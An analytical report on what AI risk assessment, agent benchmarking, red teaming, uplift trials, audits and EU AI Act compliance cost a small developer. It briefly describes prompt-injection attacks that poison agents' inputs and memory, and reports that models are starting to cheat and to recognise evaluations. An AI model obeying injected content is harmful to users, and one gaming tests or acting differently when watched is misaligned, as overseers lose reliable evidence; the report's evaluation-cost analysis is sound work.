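| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 5 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.0008 | 3 |

C's product is almost 40 times B's, although no two assessors differ by more than a factor of six on any single term, because small disagreements compound when the terms are multiplied. It helps that the assessors can see which term they disagree on most. C's misuse estimate had included criminals who steal a customer's login. After the firm's engineer explains that every login requires a physical security key, C lowers the estimate to 0.1, which brings the product to 0.005, at risk level 4.

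The assessors don't have to agree. The team records the highest estimate that survives the discussion, in this case a 4, so as not to underestimate the risk. This rule is sensible for a dangerous system, but it means that a cheap assessment can make a system look safer because nobody was there to object. Another assessor can raise the result or leave it unchanged, but can lower it only by persuading someone. If the firm had employed only B, it would have recorded a 3.

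The spreadsheet automatically produces a report card showing the highest risk level found in each group. Here too, leaving out a scenario may lower a group's level but can never raise it. The report card comes with a matrix that counts the scenarios at each severity and likelihood, and with a dated log of the reasons. Readers who look only at the report card could easily conclude that a product is safe when the assessors had only done a short search.

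This last step takes little labour, apart from the optional job of mapping each scenario to six kinds of damage to society, such as failure of critical infrastructure or breakdown of governance. With 30 scenarios, that means 180 small judgements.

### An estimate of the hours

For an illustrative estimate, suppose four assessors write three scenarios for each item, and each assessor spends four hours on every scenario. Each assessor also spends 15 minutes on every pair. One pair in 20 needs a new scenario, which takes as long as the others.

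| Work | Ten groups | 61 aspects |
|---|---|---|
| First scenarios | 30 scenarios: 480 hours | 183 scenarios: 2,928 hours |
| Checking pairs | 45 pairs: 45 hours | 1,830 pairs: 1,830 hours |
| Scenarios from pairs | 2 scenarios: 32 hours | 92 scenarios: 1,472 hours |
| Total | 557 hours | 6,230 hours |
| Time for four people working 40 hours a week | 3.5 weeks | 39 weeks |

The smaller total is closer to the setting the designers recommend for a standard assessment, in which a team rates the ten groups, uses the aspects as prompts and includes interactions. The larger total comes from one of the deepest settings. When a team moves from groups to aspects, it has about six times as many initial scenarios to write but 40 times as many pairs to check. The search for interactions, with the scenarios it produces, then takes more time than the initial scenarios.

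The deepest settings may also require the assessors to compare each scenario with a list of 26 ways in which harm can spread. For example, a small harm might build up over time, or many copies of a system might make the same mistake at once. At two minutes per comparison, four assessors would need another 104 hours in total for 30 scenarios, not counting the time to write new scenarios.

All these totals depend heavily on the assumed four hours per scenario. At one hour, the first 30 scenarios would take 120 hours, and at 12 hours they would take 1,440. Both rates are believable, since a familiar scenario such as password theft might need an hour, while one about the slow loss of public trust could take a specialist days.

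The team could also have one person spend four hours writing each scenario, have all four assessors spend an hour each rating it, and meet for an hour about one scenario in three. The first 30 scenarios would then take 120 + 120 + 40 = 280 hours instead of 480. But all four would be rating one person's idea of how the harm could happen, so they would be less likely to notice a route that the writer had missed.

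A firm can replace part of this guesswork in a day or two by writing and rating two scenarios, one in a field it knows well and one in a field it doesn't, and timing both. PRA for AI lists a detailed case study among its planned additions to the workbook. If that study recorded the assessors' time at each step, it would be more useful to a small firm than another refinement of the taxonomy.

The estimate leaves out the time assessors need to learn the method, which adds 64 hours if four people take two days each. It also leaves out the calibration exercises that experts who reviewed the framework wanted assessors to do before they begin, so that "1 in 100" means roughly the same thing to all of them. The table includes no time for running tests on the model, and it wrongly assumes that the four assessors will know enough to answer every question.

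### The time of outside specialists

Experts estimate the probabilities that the team can't, a process called expert elicitation. Even if a benchmark shows that a model solves 60% of a set of security puzzles, somebody still has to estimate how many more criminals would succeed with the model's help. Wisakanto and colleagues describe elicitation as the typical way to do this, and cite *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) on this use of benchmarks.

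If the firm asks a specialist only how likely it is that somebody misuses the agent, the specialist must guess what counts as misuse, who might attempt it and over what period, so the answer will be of little use. A better question describes the attacker's skill, the tasks the agent can and can't complete, the safeguards in place and the length of the period. The firm's own staff also have to write these questions, which adds to the hours in the table.

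In the ransomware scenario, two of the three terms needed a specialist. If that is typical, 30 scenarios produce 60 questions. Suppose these questions divide evenly among four fields, with five specialists in each. Each specialist spends two hours on background reading and ten minutes on each of 15 questions, then answers them all again after seeing the others' reasons. That takes seven hours per person, or 140 hours for all 20. With 183 scenarios, each specialist would need more than 32 hours, for a total of 650. These figures are illustrative too, and they don't include the weeks a firm might spend finding 20 suitable people and persuading them to take part.

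Few specialists will spend most of a working week on a product from a firm they don't know. The firm can ask less of them by sending only the questions that could change a decision. If the risk level is the same whether the answer is 5% or 20%, the assessors can simply record that range. If the likely answers span two or three likelihood levels and the harm is severe, the question is worth sending to a specialist. This filter might cut the 60 questions to 15.

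Wisakanto and colleagues recommend using language models to suggest scenarios, which people then sort and correct. This is a more modest task than replacing the specialists. People can delete a bad scenario before it does much damage, but they would have more trouble catching a bad probability, because it looks much like a good one.

Asking one model the same question 20 times also gives less independent answers than asking 20 people. The runs share the same training, so they can repeat the same error, and their close agreement would give a false impression of certainty. Even different models may have learned from much the same sources. Before relying on simulated specialists, a firm could test them on questions with known answers, such as last year's rates of a certain kind of fraud, and compare their results with those of people in the field. Good results would still not prove much about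 events that have never happened. It is safer to use simulated specialists to find badly worded questions before the human specialists see them.

### What nuclear power can and cannot tell a small developer

Nuclear operators have used probabilistic risk assessment for decades, and their staffing suggests that the hours above cover only the start of the work. EPRI's *PRA Workforce Development*, training material for the nuclear industry, calls the method a critical engineering subspecialty. Utilities must keep training people to maintain their risk models. General courses do not fully qualify an engineer, who must also learn the particular plant's model.

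An AI developer that treated its assessment as a one-time project would overlook this maintenance. If a fifth of the 30 original scenarios needed new work after each significant release, and each took the same 16 hours, every release would add 96 hours. Six significant releases a year would require 576 hours of updates, more than the first assessment by groups. The time needed to keep an assessment up to date may matter more to a small firm than the time needed to produce it.

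Scaling the staff time or price of a reactor study down to the size of an AI company would be misleading, though. A language model is much harder than a reactor to divide into parts with known failure rates, and Wisakanto and colleagues add that fine-tuning or a new release can change how an AI system makes decisions. A nuclear engineer has far more parts to model than an AI assessor, but also has much more data to work with and can use the model again the next year.

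A nuclear assessment can trace sequences of events to a well-defined physical outcome, damage to the reactor core, while the AI workbook continues into the economy, politics and the natural world. Assessing a narrow AI product could take a tiny fraction of the work needed for a reactor. For a capable general-purpose model, however, the list of consequences has no obvious end, and a team could use up almost any budget without finishing.

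The nuclear comparison is therefore more useful for deciding how to organise an assessment than for estimating its cost. The coding-agent firm will probably need someone who understands this product's scenarios to maintain the assessment between releases, even if that is only part of the person's job.

### Signs that an assessment had too little money

A customer, investor or regulator who receives a finished assessment can often tell whether the team had enough time. The quickest check is the code on the report card. In AML-120-v0.9.1-alpha-T, for example, "120" is the assessment's depth and "T" means a team did it. An assessment by one person isn't necessarily bad, but it lacks other independent estimates, which might have been higher.

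Copied scenarios are another sign. The workbook offers sample harms at each severity level, such as a new scam that a criminal uses a few times to steal about $20 million. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may anchor on such examples and overlook stranger risks. A rushed team may even paste the examples into the log. A reader can check for this by swapping in the name of an unrelated product. If the scenario still makes sense, the assessors probably never connected it to the system. A scenario written for the coding agent would mention the customer's access keys, the safety filter and the kinds of commands the agent can run.

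Numbers given without reasons are easy to spot. The log might give a 1% chance of misuse without explaining who would attempt it, or rate every scenario as equally likely. If four assessors' supposedly independent estimates match exactly, they probably copied from one another. The log should also contain a few results that changed after discussion, because people who think separately about rare events seldom agree at first.

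Low ratings deserve the closest reading, especially when they depend on a claim that the system can't do something. A team that can't afford tests may make that claim simply because it never saw the system do it. The log should name the test, the version tested and how hard the testers tried. If the version in the log is older than the one on sale, the evidence may no longer apply.

A reader should also count the scenarios. Suppose a report card shows low risk in all ten groups, but the matrix contains only 11 scenarios. At least nine of the groups then had a single scenario each, and the low levels may reflect how little the assessors looked. That could be reasonable for some groups. For example, a coding agent may not need much attention under "biosphere". The log should explain, in as little as one sentence, why the assessors stopped.

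A long log is weaker evidence of work than it used to be, because a language model can fill every field with fluent reasons in a few minutes. A reviewer who doubts the work can choose two entries and ask the assessors to work out the numbers again in conversation, since people who spent four hours on a scenario will remember what they argued about.

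## Pricing tests, human studies and outside assessors

The specialists who estimate probabilities need evidence, which costs money to gather. An automated test of one agent may cost a couple of hundred dollars, while continuous outside audits might cost several million dollars a year. Most published figures are from the low end of that range and usually cover only API fees, which a model's supplier charges for every token (a word or part of a word) that the model reads or writes.

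### Automated tests

*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reported one of the lowest costs, an estimated total of about $1,500 in API fees for testing seven agents, or $214 per agent. The agents order food, book restaurants and arrange travel. In each of 750 tasks, an attacker interfered with something the agent relied on, such as the user's request, a product listing or the agent's memory. These attacks, which are similar to the poisoned documentation in the coding agent's scenario, succeeded 25% to 60% of the time, depending on the agent.

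That estimate looks too low. The paper assumes that each agent read 100 million tokens and wrote 50 million, which comes to about $2,430 at the prices it lists. Several of the agents also ran on fairly cheap models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Human annotators spent another 45 hours checking about 1,750 of the results, which would cost $1,800 at an illustrative $40 an hour. These figures don't include the work of designing the attacks.

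Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on a much broader set of tests. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The agents made 21,730 attempts at tasks, at an average cost of $1.84 each. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, later counted 242 runs on the same leaderboard, each testing one agent on one benchmark, at a total cost of about $46,000. Ndzomga puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800, but the paper's cost table lists seven benchmarks, whose medians add up to $790.

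Costs vary widely around the median. On one set of 50 software problems, the price per problem ranged from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1 on a high setting. The most expensive runs on the seven benchmarks add up to $7,630, almost ten times the median.

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports prices, collected in June 2026, for running newer models once through each of five benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, cost $715 to $935, depending on the model. SWE-bench Multimodal, with 517 problems, cost $641 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $2,270 with a model the paper lists as Claude 5. Gemini was the most expensive of the three models on the first benchmark and the cheapest on the second, so a firm can't predict its bill from a supplier's price list alone.

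Tests in which an agent does research cost more, because the agent also needs rented processors. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates a cost of about $5,500 for MLE-Bench, in which an agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions, and about $9,500 for PaperBench, in which it tries to reproduce 20 research papers. The coding-agent firm would rarely need either test, but a start-up that had trained a highly capable model might.

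| Test | Published price | Date and models | Not included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky-Bench (Zheng and colleagues) | About $1,500 for seven agents | 2026; GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and five others | Human checking, building the tests |
| Seven leaderboard benchmarks (Ndzomga) | About $800 per agent (median) | 2026; many models, including Claude Opus 4.1 | Most repeats, staff time |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (Shi and colleagues) | $641 to $2,270 per pass | June 2026; Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude 5 | Repeats, staff time |
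| MLE-Bench (Hugging Face) | About $5,500 per pass | April 2026 estimate; o1-preview | Repeats, grading and retries |
| PaperBench (Hugging Face) | About $9,500 per pass | April 2026 estimate; o1 | Repeats, staff time |

### From one pass to a full bill

A developer that wants to rely on its test results will usually run each test more than once, because agents behave differently each time and one success may be luck. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when measured by consistency over eight runs. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

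The developer must also test more than one version. If it fixes a weakness, it needs to check that the fix worked and broke nothing else. Shi and colleagues write that a single development cycle may involve dozens of benchmark runs.

Testing the agent under several settings multiplies the cost again. The firm might test it with the safety filter on and off, or with different scaffolds (the software around a model that manages its tools, memory and retries). Hugging Face reports that in one comparison, the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold across agent configurations.

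Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, more tools or a larger token budget. If testers stop too early, a firm may wrongly conclude that its agent can't do something. It is hard to know how much elicitation is enough. One approach is to report the score at the highest reasonable level of spending, but METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that this is not well defined if the score never levels off. Extra spending can also be wasted, since more reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the leaderboard's comparisons.

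Here is how the bill might grow for the coding-agent firm. Only the $800 is a measured price, and the multipliers are illustrative.

| Step | Multiply by | Bill so far |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through the seven benchmarks | – | $800 |
| Five repeats | 5 | $4,000 |
| Three versions of the agent | 3 | $12,000 |
| Safety filter on and off | 2 | $24,000 |
| Three times the token budget | 3 | $72,000 |

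If the agent cost as much as the most expensive runs on the leaderboard, the bill would reach $228,900 even without the larger token budget. The firm could cut the $72,000 to $27,200 by testing the two early versions once each, with the normal budget, and keeping the repeats and the larger budget for the version it plans to release. But it would then know less about whether its fixes had made a difference.

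*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed 29,923 attempts by agents built on 54 models, but many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark were missing because of the expense.

### Cheaper models, more expensive tests

These bills may not shrink as models get cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) studied prices from April 2024 to November 2025 on three benchmarks, covering science questions, mathematics and software. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 per year, while the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year.

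Both can be true because the best model keeps changing, and each new one tends to use more computation per question. Suppose a benchmark run last year used 50 million tokens at $2 per million and cost $100. This year the price per token is ten times lower, so a model that does equally well with the same number of tokens costs $10 to test. But the new best model is larger or reasons for longer, and it needs 100 times as much computation to score slightly higher, so its run costs $1,000.

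The trends are uncertain, since the samples of frontier models have only five to seven entries per benchmark. On the software benchmark, the price of reaching a given score fell by an estimated factor of 4.7 a year, but the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so it may not have fallen at all. The analysis also leaves out newer agent benchmarks, which Gundlach and colleagues describe as becoming prohibitively expensive.

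Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, argues that recent training methods will keep the cost of running models high because they mostly teach models to make use of longer outputs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given capability level falls fast and that his argument rests on little data.

Smaller developers can expect to pay less each year for the same tests if their models stay at the same level of ability. Those that keep up with the frontier should budget for more, even if their suppliers cut the price per token.

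### What a clean result can show

At the leaderboard's average of $1.84 per attempt, the coding-agent firm's 200-task test for wrongly deleted files would cost $368. If the agent wrongly deleted nothing, the firm could estimate the highest plausible failure rate with a statistical rule of thumb. After n independent trials without a failure, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 1.5% for 200 trials. If customers gave the agent 10,000 similar tasks a month, it could still wrongly delete files in about 150 of them.

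The bill rises quickly as the firm tries to rule out rarer failures:

- To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the agent needs 3,000 clean attempts, which would cost about $5,500.
- To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, it needs 300,000 clean attempts, which would cost about $552,000.

Several likelihood levels in a probabilistic risk assessment are even lower, so the firm will have to argue for them another way.

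The rule also assumes that the test works and that its tasks resemble real use. Tests of agents are often faulty. According to Hugging Face, a "do-nothing" agent passed 38% of the tasks in the original version of one airline customer-service benchmark. On two other benchmarks, errors in the test environment occurred in about 40% of runs. A firm that looks only at the final score would mistake some of these faults for its agent's performance. To catch them, it has to pay someone to read the logs, in addition to paying the API bill.

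The models may also recognise the test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told the news site Axios that models are starting to cheat more and to learn when someone is evaluating them (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). If a model recognises a test, running it 1,000 more times would only measure more precisely how the model behaves when it is being watched.

### Building new tests and hiring attackers

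No public benchmark tests the coding-agent firm's own product, which has access to customers' keys, so the firm has to write its own tasks. If each of 200 tasks takes an hour and a half to write and check, at an illustrative $75 an hour, the set costs $22,500 to produce, about 60 times the cost of running it once.

A test also needs something to compare the results with. Hugging Face estimates that one pass of RE-Bench, which METR built to measure how well agents do AI research, costs $140 to $840 in computing. For comparison, METR also collected 71 attempts by human experts, each lasting up to eight hours. That is up to 568 hours of skilled work, which would cost $56,800 at an illustrative $100 an hour. Later users of the benchmark can reuse these human results, but a firm with an unusual product may have to collect its own.

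Test materials may be expensive. EquiStamp, a company that tests AI models for others, was asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws in software. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that to do this responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws on a market where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000. He would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would therefore cost $500,000 to $1 million, and each would lose much of its value as a test once the software's maker fixed it. One AI company dismissed the problem and told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would be cheaper, but it would mean testing on software that other people are using.

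Expert red teaming appears to have no public price list. For example, four specialists who spend two weeks attacking the coding agent at $200 an hour each would cost $64,000. A firm could hire less experienced people for a quarter of that, but *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that how well red teaming works depends on skill.

### A trial with 153 novices

Some questions can only be answered with human subjects. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This result did not show whether novices could use a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do, according to a post for METR (2026) by a researcher who helped run a trial on that question.

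Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading language models and the internet, and 76 to have only the internet. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Independent judges assessed the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

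There appears to be no public figure for what the trial cost. If every participant had attended every session, they would have spent 23,868 hours in the laboratory. At an illustrative $20 an hour, paying them would cost about $477,000, before the laboratory, the materials, the safety training or the research staff. (Some participants left early, so the real number of hours was lower.)

Even a study of this size did not settle its main question. Only four people in the group with language models and five in the internet group completed the three core tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut novices' chances by three quarters or more than doubled them. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis that combined all five estimated that the models raised success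 by a factor of 1.4, but that estimate is also uncertain, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial had trouble because few people in either group succeeded. By a standard formula, researchers would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as the trial had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's 6.6% success rate. The result would supply only one input to a probabilistic assessment, which is how much the models of mid-2025 raised a novice's chance of success at one kind of work.

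GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says the main barrier to more trials like this is a shortage of talent, especially people who can run the operations, "not cost". That may be right for a research field with wealthy donors, but a firm of 20 people would have trouble with both talent and cost. The post also says that many other critical threats will probably need trials that are substantially harder to design and carry out, such as tests of how much a model helps people who are already experts.

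The cheap biology test, on which o3 beat the virologists, suggested a large benefit to novices, but the trial did not find one. In another field, a cheap test could just as well miss a danger.

### Outside assessors

*Frontier AI Auditing* has the best public figures for the cost of outside audits. It estimates $300,000 to $600,000 for the lightest level, $1 million or more for a more thorough audit lasting several months, and several million dollars a year for continuous audits, which are not yet practical. Several of the paper's authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which test models, so they should have some idea of the costs. But these are rough estimates for frontier developers, not price quotes. Assessors usually work under individual, confidential contracts, so a smaller developer has no published fees to compare.

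The developer also has to spend money on giving auditors access. At a minimum, auditors need API access to the system without tight usage limits. They may also need a version without safeguards, to find out how bad things could get if the safeguards failed. They may ask for incident reports, records of decisions and interviews with staff, and some of the work may require a secure environment. Preparing all this takes engineers away from the product, and a firm of 20 people may have only one engineer who can do it.

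If the coding agent runs on another company's model, its developer can't provide some of this access however much it spends, because the supplier holds the model's weights and any version without safeguards. The outside assessor can examine the tools, the filter and how the agent handles customers' keys, but the developer would have to persuade the supplier to allow deeper access.

Large developers don't always give outside testers good access to their models. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they had only days to study a model before release, where they once had weeks. Several groups often had to share one connection with a usage cap, which prevented large tests. Chan blamed access being voluntary, because testers who depend on a company's permission have to stay on good terms with it. A small developer that pays for its own audit can offer better conditions, but a paid assessor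 may hesitate to criticise a client whose next contract it needs.

There seem to be no public figures for how many people are qualified to do this work or how long a new client has to wait. Christoph (2026), in the opinion article *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, says the pool of qualified evaluators "remains thin", citing a proposal from researchers at RAND. *Frontier AI Auditing* also treats the supply of talent as a bottleneck. An auditor needs to understand AI evaluation, security and governance, and sometimes biology. Few people know all of these fields, so an audit may need several organisations, which then have to coordinate. Demand is likely to grow when the Illinois audit requirement takes effect in 2028, and the large developers that have to comply will be able to outbid a start-up that wants a voluntary audit.

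Some assessors may turn down the riskiest work. They usually have far less money than the companies they examine, and a lawsuit over a missed danger or an unwelcome finding could cost them much more than their fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that they might therefore decline to assess the systems for which an independent view is most valuable. A small developer with a highly capable model could be refused for this reason even if it could pay.

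A developer that does find an assessor should check what kind of conclusion the assessor is promising before it signs a contract. A typical conclusion from the lightest kind of audit would be that three weeks of testing through an API found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This would not cover abilities that appear only with more sophisticated elicitation, and the auditor would have accepted much of what the company said about itself without checking it.

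## Comparing the cost with what a small developer has

A $72,000 bill for automated tests is trivial for some developers, but others could pay an engineer's salary with that money. Judging whether a firm can afford the tests means comparing the bill with another figure, such as the cost of training the model, the firm's yearly budget or its sales. Published comparisons differ widely in which figure they use, and that choice can change the answer more than any error in the bill.

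### From 1.34% to almost half

In December 2023, EU negotiators were about to settle the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit that wanted tougher rules than the negotiators were considering, estimated the cost of complying with the strictest draft, the European Parliament's Article 28b. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) concluded that the cost would be negligible, at 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in a model.

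| Item | Model trained with 10^24 operations | Model trained with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| Investment in the model | €60.7 million | €1,993 million |
| Published share | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The cost of the internal evaluation consists of salaries. Three operations and legal staff earn €200,000 a year each, two researchers earn €424,906 each, and all five work on the model for three months. The researchers' salary comes from an Anthropic job advertisement and was the highest The Future Society could find. The evaluation takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in training compute.

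One round of external evaluation costs about €92,000. That covers ten days of outside experts at $3,000 a day, €30,000 in flat fees, and a month's help from the developer's own staff. At 10^24 operations, The Future Society expected one model in ten to fail and need a second round, which raises the average to €101,162. At 10^26 operations, each round lasts three months, and nine models in ten fail the first time.

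These allowances look generous for a company that already tests its models. Five people working for three months work about 2,600 hours in total, more than four times the illustrative 557 hours for a probabilistic assessment of the ten groups.

The investment figure is harder to defend for a small firm, because most of it is a labour cost that a firm of 20 people wouldn't have. At 10^24 operations, chips, other hardware and energy account for €19.3 million of the €60.7 million. The other €41.4 million, about two thirds, is a year of labour. The Future Society took half of OpenAI's staff costs for 2022 and used that sum as the labour cost for every developer, whatever the size of its model. That made some sense at the time, because it counted only six companies with models above 10^24 operations: Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. (The published 1.34% counts the compliance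 cost as part of the investment; without it, the share is 1.36%.)

The Future Society also assumed that developers buy their chips. It argued that cloud companies often lacked big enough clusters for such a training run, so developers had to invest in their own. A firm that can rent pays only for the hours it uses. Suppose a rented processor performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs €2.50 an hour, both illustrative figures:

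10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 694,000 processor-hours

694,000 × €2.50 ≈ €1.74 million

The same compliance bill now looks very different depending on what it is compared with.

| What the €823,662 is compared with | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Future Society's investment figure | €60.7 million | 1.4% |
| The same hardware and energy, with €5 million of labour | €24.3 million | 3.4% |
| The whole budget of a firm with €5 million | €5 million | 16% |
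| One rented training run at illustrative prices | €1.74 million | 47% |

The bottom row overstates the burden, because no firm spends money only on its final training run. If the firm spent as much again on failed and exploratory runs, and paid 20 people an illustrative €100,000 each, it would spend about €5.5 million in total. The bill would be 15% of that, close to the figure for the firm with €5 million. That is not negligible, but it might be bearable for a firm whose investors expected it.

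The cost would also differ for a small developer. The Future Society used San Francisco salaries, which it estimated at two to three times the European level. Halving the salaries reduces the total to about €623,000, or 12% of a €5 million budget. But the estimate covers only work beyond the red teaming that the companies already did, and a small firm may have no red team. If it hired two researchers for a year at the same top salary, the original total would double to €1.67 million, a third of its budget.

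Negotiators replaced Article 28b before the Act passed. The adopted law does not require a systemic-risk assessment for a model trained with 10^24 operations, so the firm with €5 million would be doing this work voluntarily. At the legal threshold of 10^25 operations, an assessment would cost about €981,000 by The Future Society's method, which is 0.42% of the investment and under 6% of the cost of a rented training run at the illustrative prices above. For the start-up that spent $150 million on computing for a model above 10^26 operations, a €1.4 million assessment would add roughly 1% to its computing costs.

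The cost is therefore heaviest for firms well below the threshold, and the EU does not require most of them to do the work. The firms it does cover have usually spent so much on training that even a bill several times larger would add only modestly to their spending. That supports The Future Society's conclusion for frontier developers, but not its confidence that stricter duties at 10^24 operations would not harm innovation.

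The Code of Practice, which now spells out the duties for the largest models, doesn't estimate the cost of meeting them. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the Code states only that the work "merits significant investment of time and resources".

### Official estimates for high-risk systems

Figures that people quote as "the cost of the AI Act" often concern the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems. These rules depend on how a customer will use a product rather than on how much compute went into a model. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* explains that a system can fall into this category because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, or because it serves a sensitive purpose such as hiring, education, law enforcement or running critical infrastructure.

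An ordinary coding agent fits neither description. A version sold to rank job applicants by their programming would probably be high-risk, even if it used the same model. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The most detailed estimate comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). CEPS, a Brussels think tank, did the research for the European Commission in late 2020 with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. They imagined a typical system that costs €170,000 to develop and listed the tasks that the law would add:

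- 343 hours of staff time at €32 an hour: €10,977
- extra data: €500
- security testing: €5,000
- a fifth of an employee's year: €12,800
- total per year: €29,277, or 17% of the system's value

Most of this pays for work other than risk assessment, such as checking training data, keeping records and writing instructions for users. Only 79 of the 343 hours go to accuracy, robustness and security, about a seventh of the 557 hours for a probabilistic assessment. In those 79 hours the firm must think of threats, test the system against hostile inputs, work with outside experts and run trials in realistic conditions. The budget for security testing includes 30 hours of an outside red team at €200 an hour, which comes to €6,000, but the study rounds it down to €5,000.

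The hourly rate of €32 is also doubtful. Most of the specialists who saw the research team's figures at a workshop thought it was too low for people who work on AI. At €100 an hour, for example, the 343 hours would cost €34,300, and the yearly total would rise to about €52,600.

However, many firms already do some of these tasks, and the study adjusts its estimate for this. It projected that the average yearly cost would fall to €18,629 by 2025, or 11% of the system's value, as more firms became familiar with similar rules. The adjustment is based on how much data each industry uses, which is a rough guide to whether a particular start-up keeps good records.

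### The quality system and its fixed costs

A quality management system costs far more than the yearly tasks. It consists of a company's written procedures for designing, testing and changing its products, and the audits that check whether staff follow them. The study estimates that a firm without one would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set it up and get one AI product through the legal checks. A firm that only had to upgrade an existing system would pay €117,750 to €174,800. Either firm would then pay €71,400 a year, mostly for a full-time person to maintain the system.

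These figures come largely from one specialist, Koen Cobbaert, who works on health software at Philips. He described what a firm of 100 people would spend to launch a medical device. Of the 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop, six considered his numbers the most realistic. Medical software is a sensible comparison because its mistakes can also injure people, but nobody had yet built a quality system for the AI Act and recorded what it cost.

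To adjust the estimate for smaller firms, the research team treated half of most set-up and audit costs as fixed. The yearly audit and the full-time person are fixed entirely. The other costs grow with the number of staff:

Total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (staff ÷ 100)

The table applies this formula to a firm with no quality system, for one product in the first year. The study gives the totals for 50 and 100 employees, and the total for 20 is calculated from its formula.

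| Employees | Total cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | €187,000 to €269,000 | €9,300 to €13,400 |
| 50 | €216,000 to €319,000 | €4,300 to €6,400 |
| 100 | €264,400 to €401,450 | €2,600 to €4,000 |

The 20-person firm pays about three and a half times as much per employee as the 100-person firm. This figure is useful for planning, but it doesn't prove that regulation burdens small firms more, because the researchers assumed that costs split evenly between fixed and variable. If a consultant could sell a 20-person firm a standard set of procedures for €20,000, the fixed part would be much smaller. Some workshop participants suggested that small firms share a platform for this purpose.

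In 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, wrote that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product and that the law would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) replied that the Center had misused CEPS's work in both figures.

CEPS was right to dispute the €30 billion figure. The critics had apparently reached it by applying the 17% to all spending on AI, but CEPS had assumed that only about 10% of systems would be high-risk. The full 17% also applies only to a firm that doesn't already do any of the required tasks.

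CEPS had a weaker case against the €400,000 figure. It suggested that the critics had added the €330,000 for setting up a quality system to the €71,400 for a year's upkeep. But its own study adds the same two costs to get €401,450 for a 100-person firm's first year. The critics quoted the top of the range, which applies to a firm without an existing quality system, and small firms are more likely than large ones to lack one.

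According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left the quality system out of the official impact assessment because most companies that make AI systems already have one, and called including it "misleading". This seems reasonable for makers of medical devices or lifts, but a start-up that has only sold software to other businesses may never have needed a quality system.

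The other official figures are hard to check. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated in 2024 that a high-risk system would cost roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year after that. The article doesn't break down these figures, so a firm can't tell whether they include a quality system or what size of company the office had in mind. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes a much lower range to the Commission, €23,850 to €40,400 per system for products already under safety and quality rules, but doesn't name the source document. A firm's existing procedures could explain part of the more than tenfold gap between the two estimates.

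None of these figures is a suitable budget for a small developer planning for the gravest risks. A firm could spend €300,000 complying with the high-risk rules and have excellent records of a hiring tool, but never test whether the tool's underlying model could help someone hack a bank. A firm that did test its model thoroughly for cyber offence could still lack the procedures those rules require.

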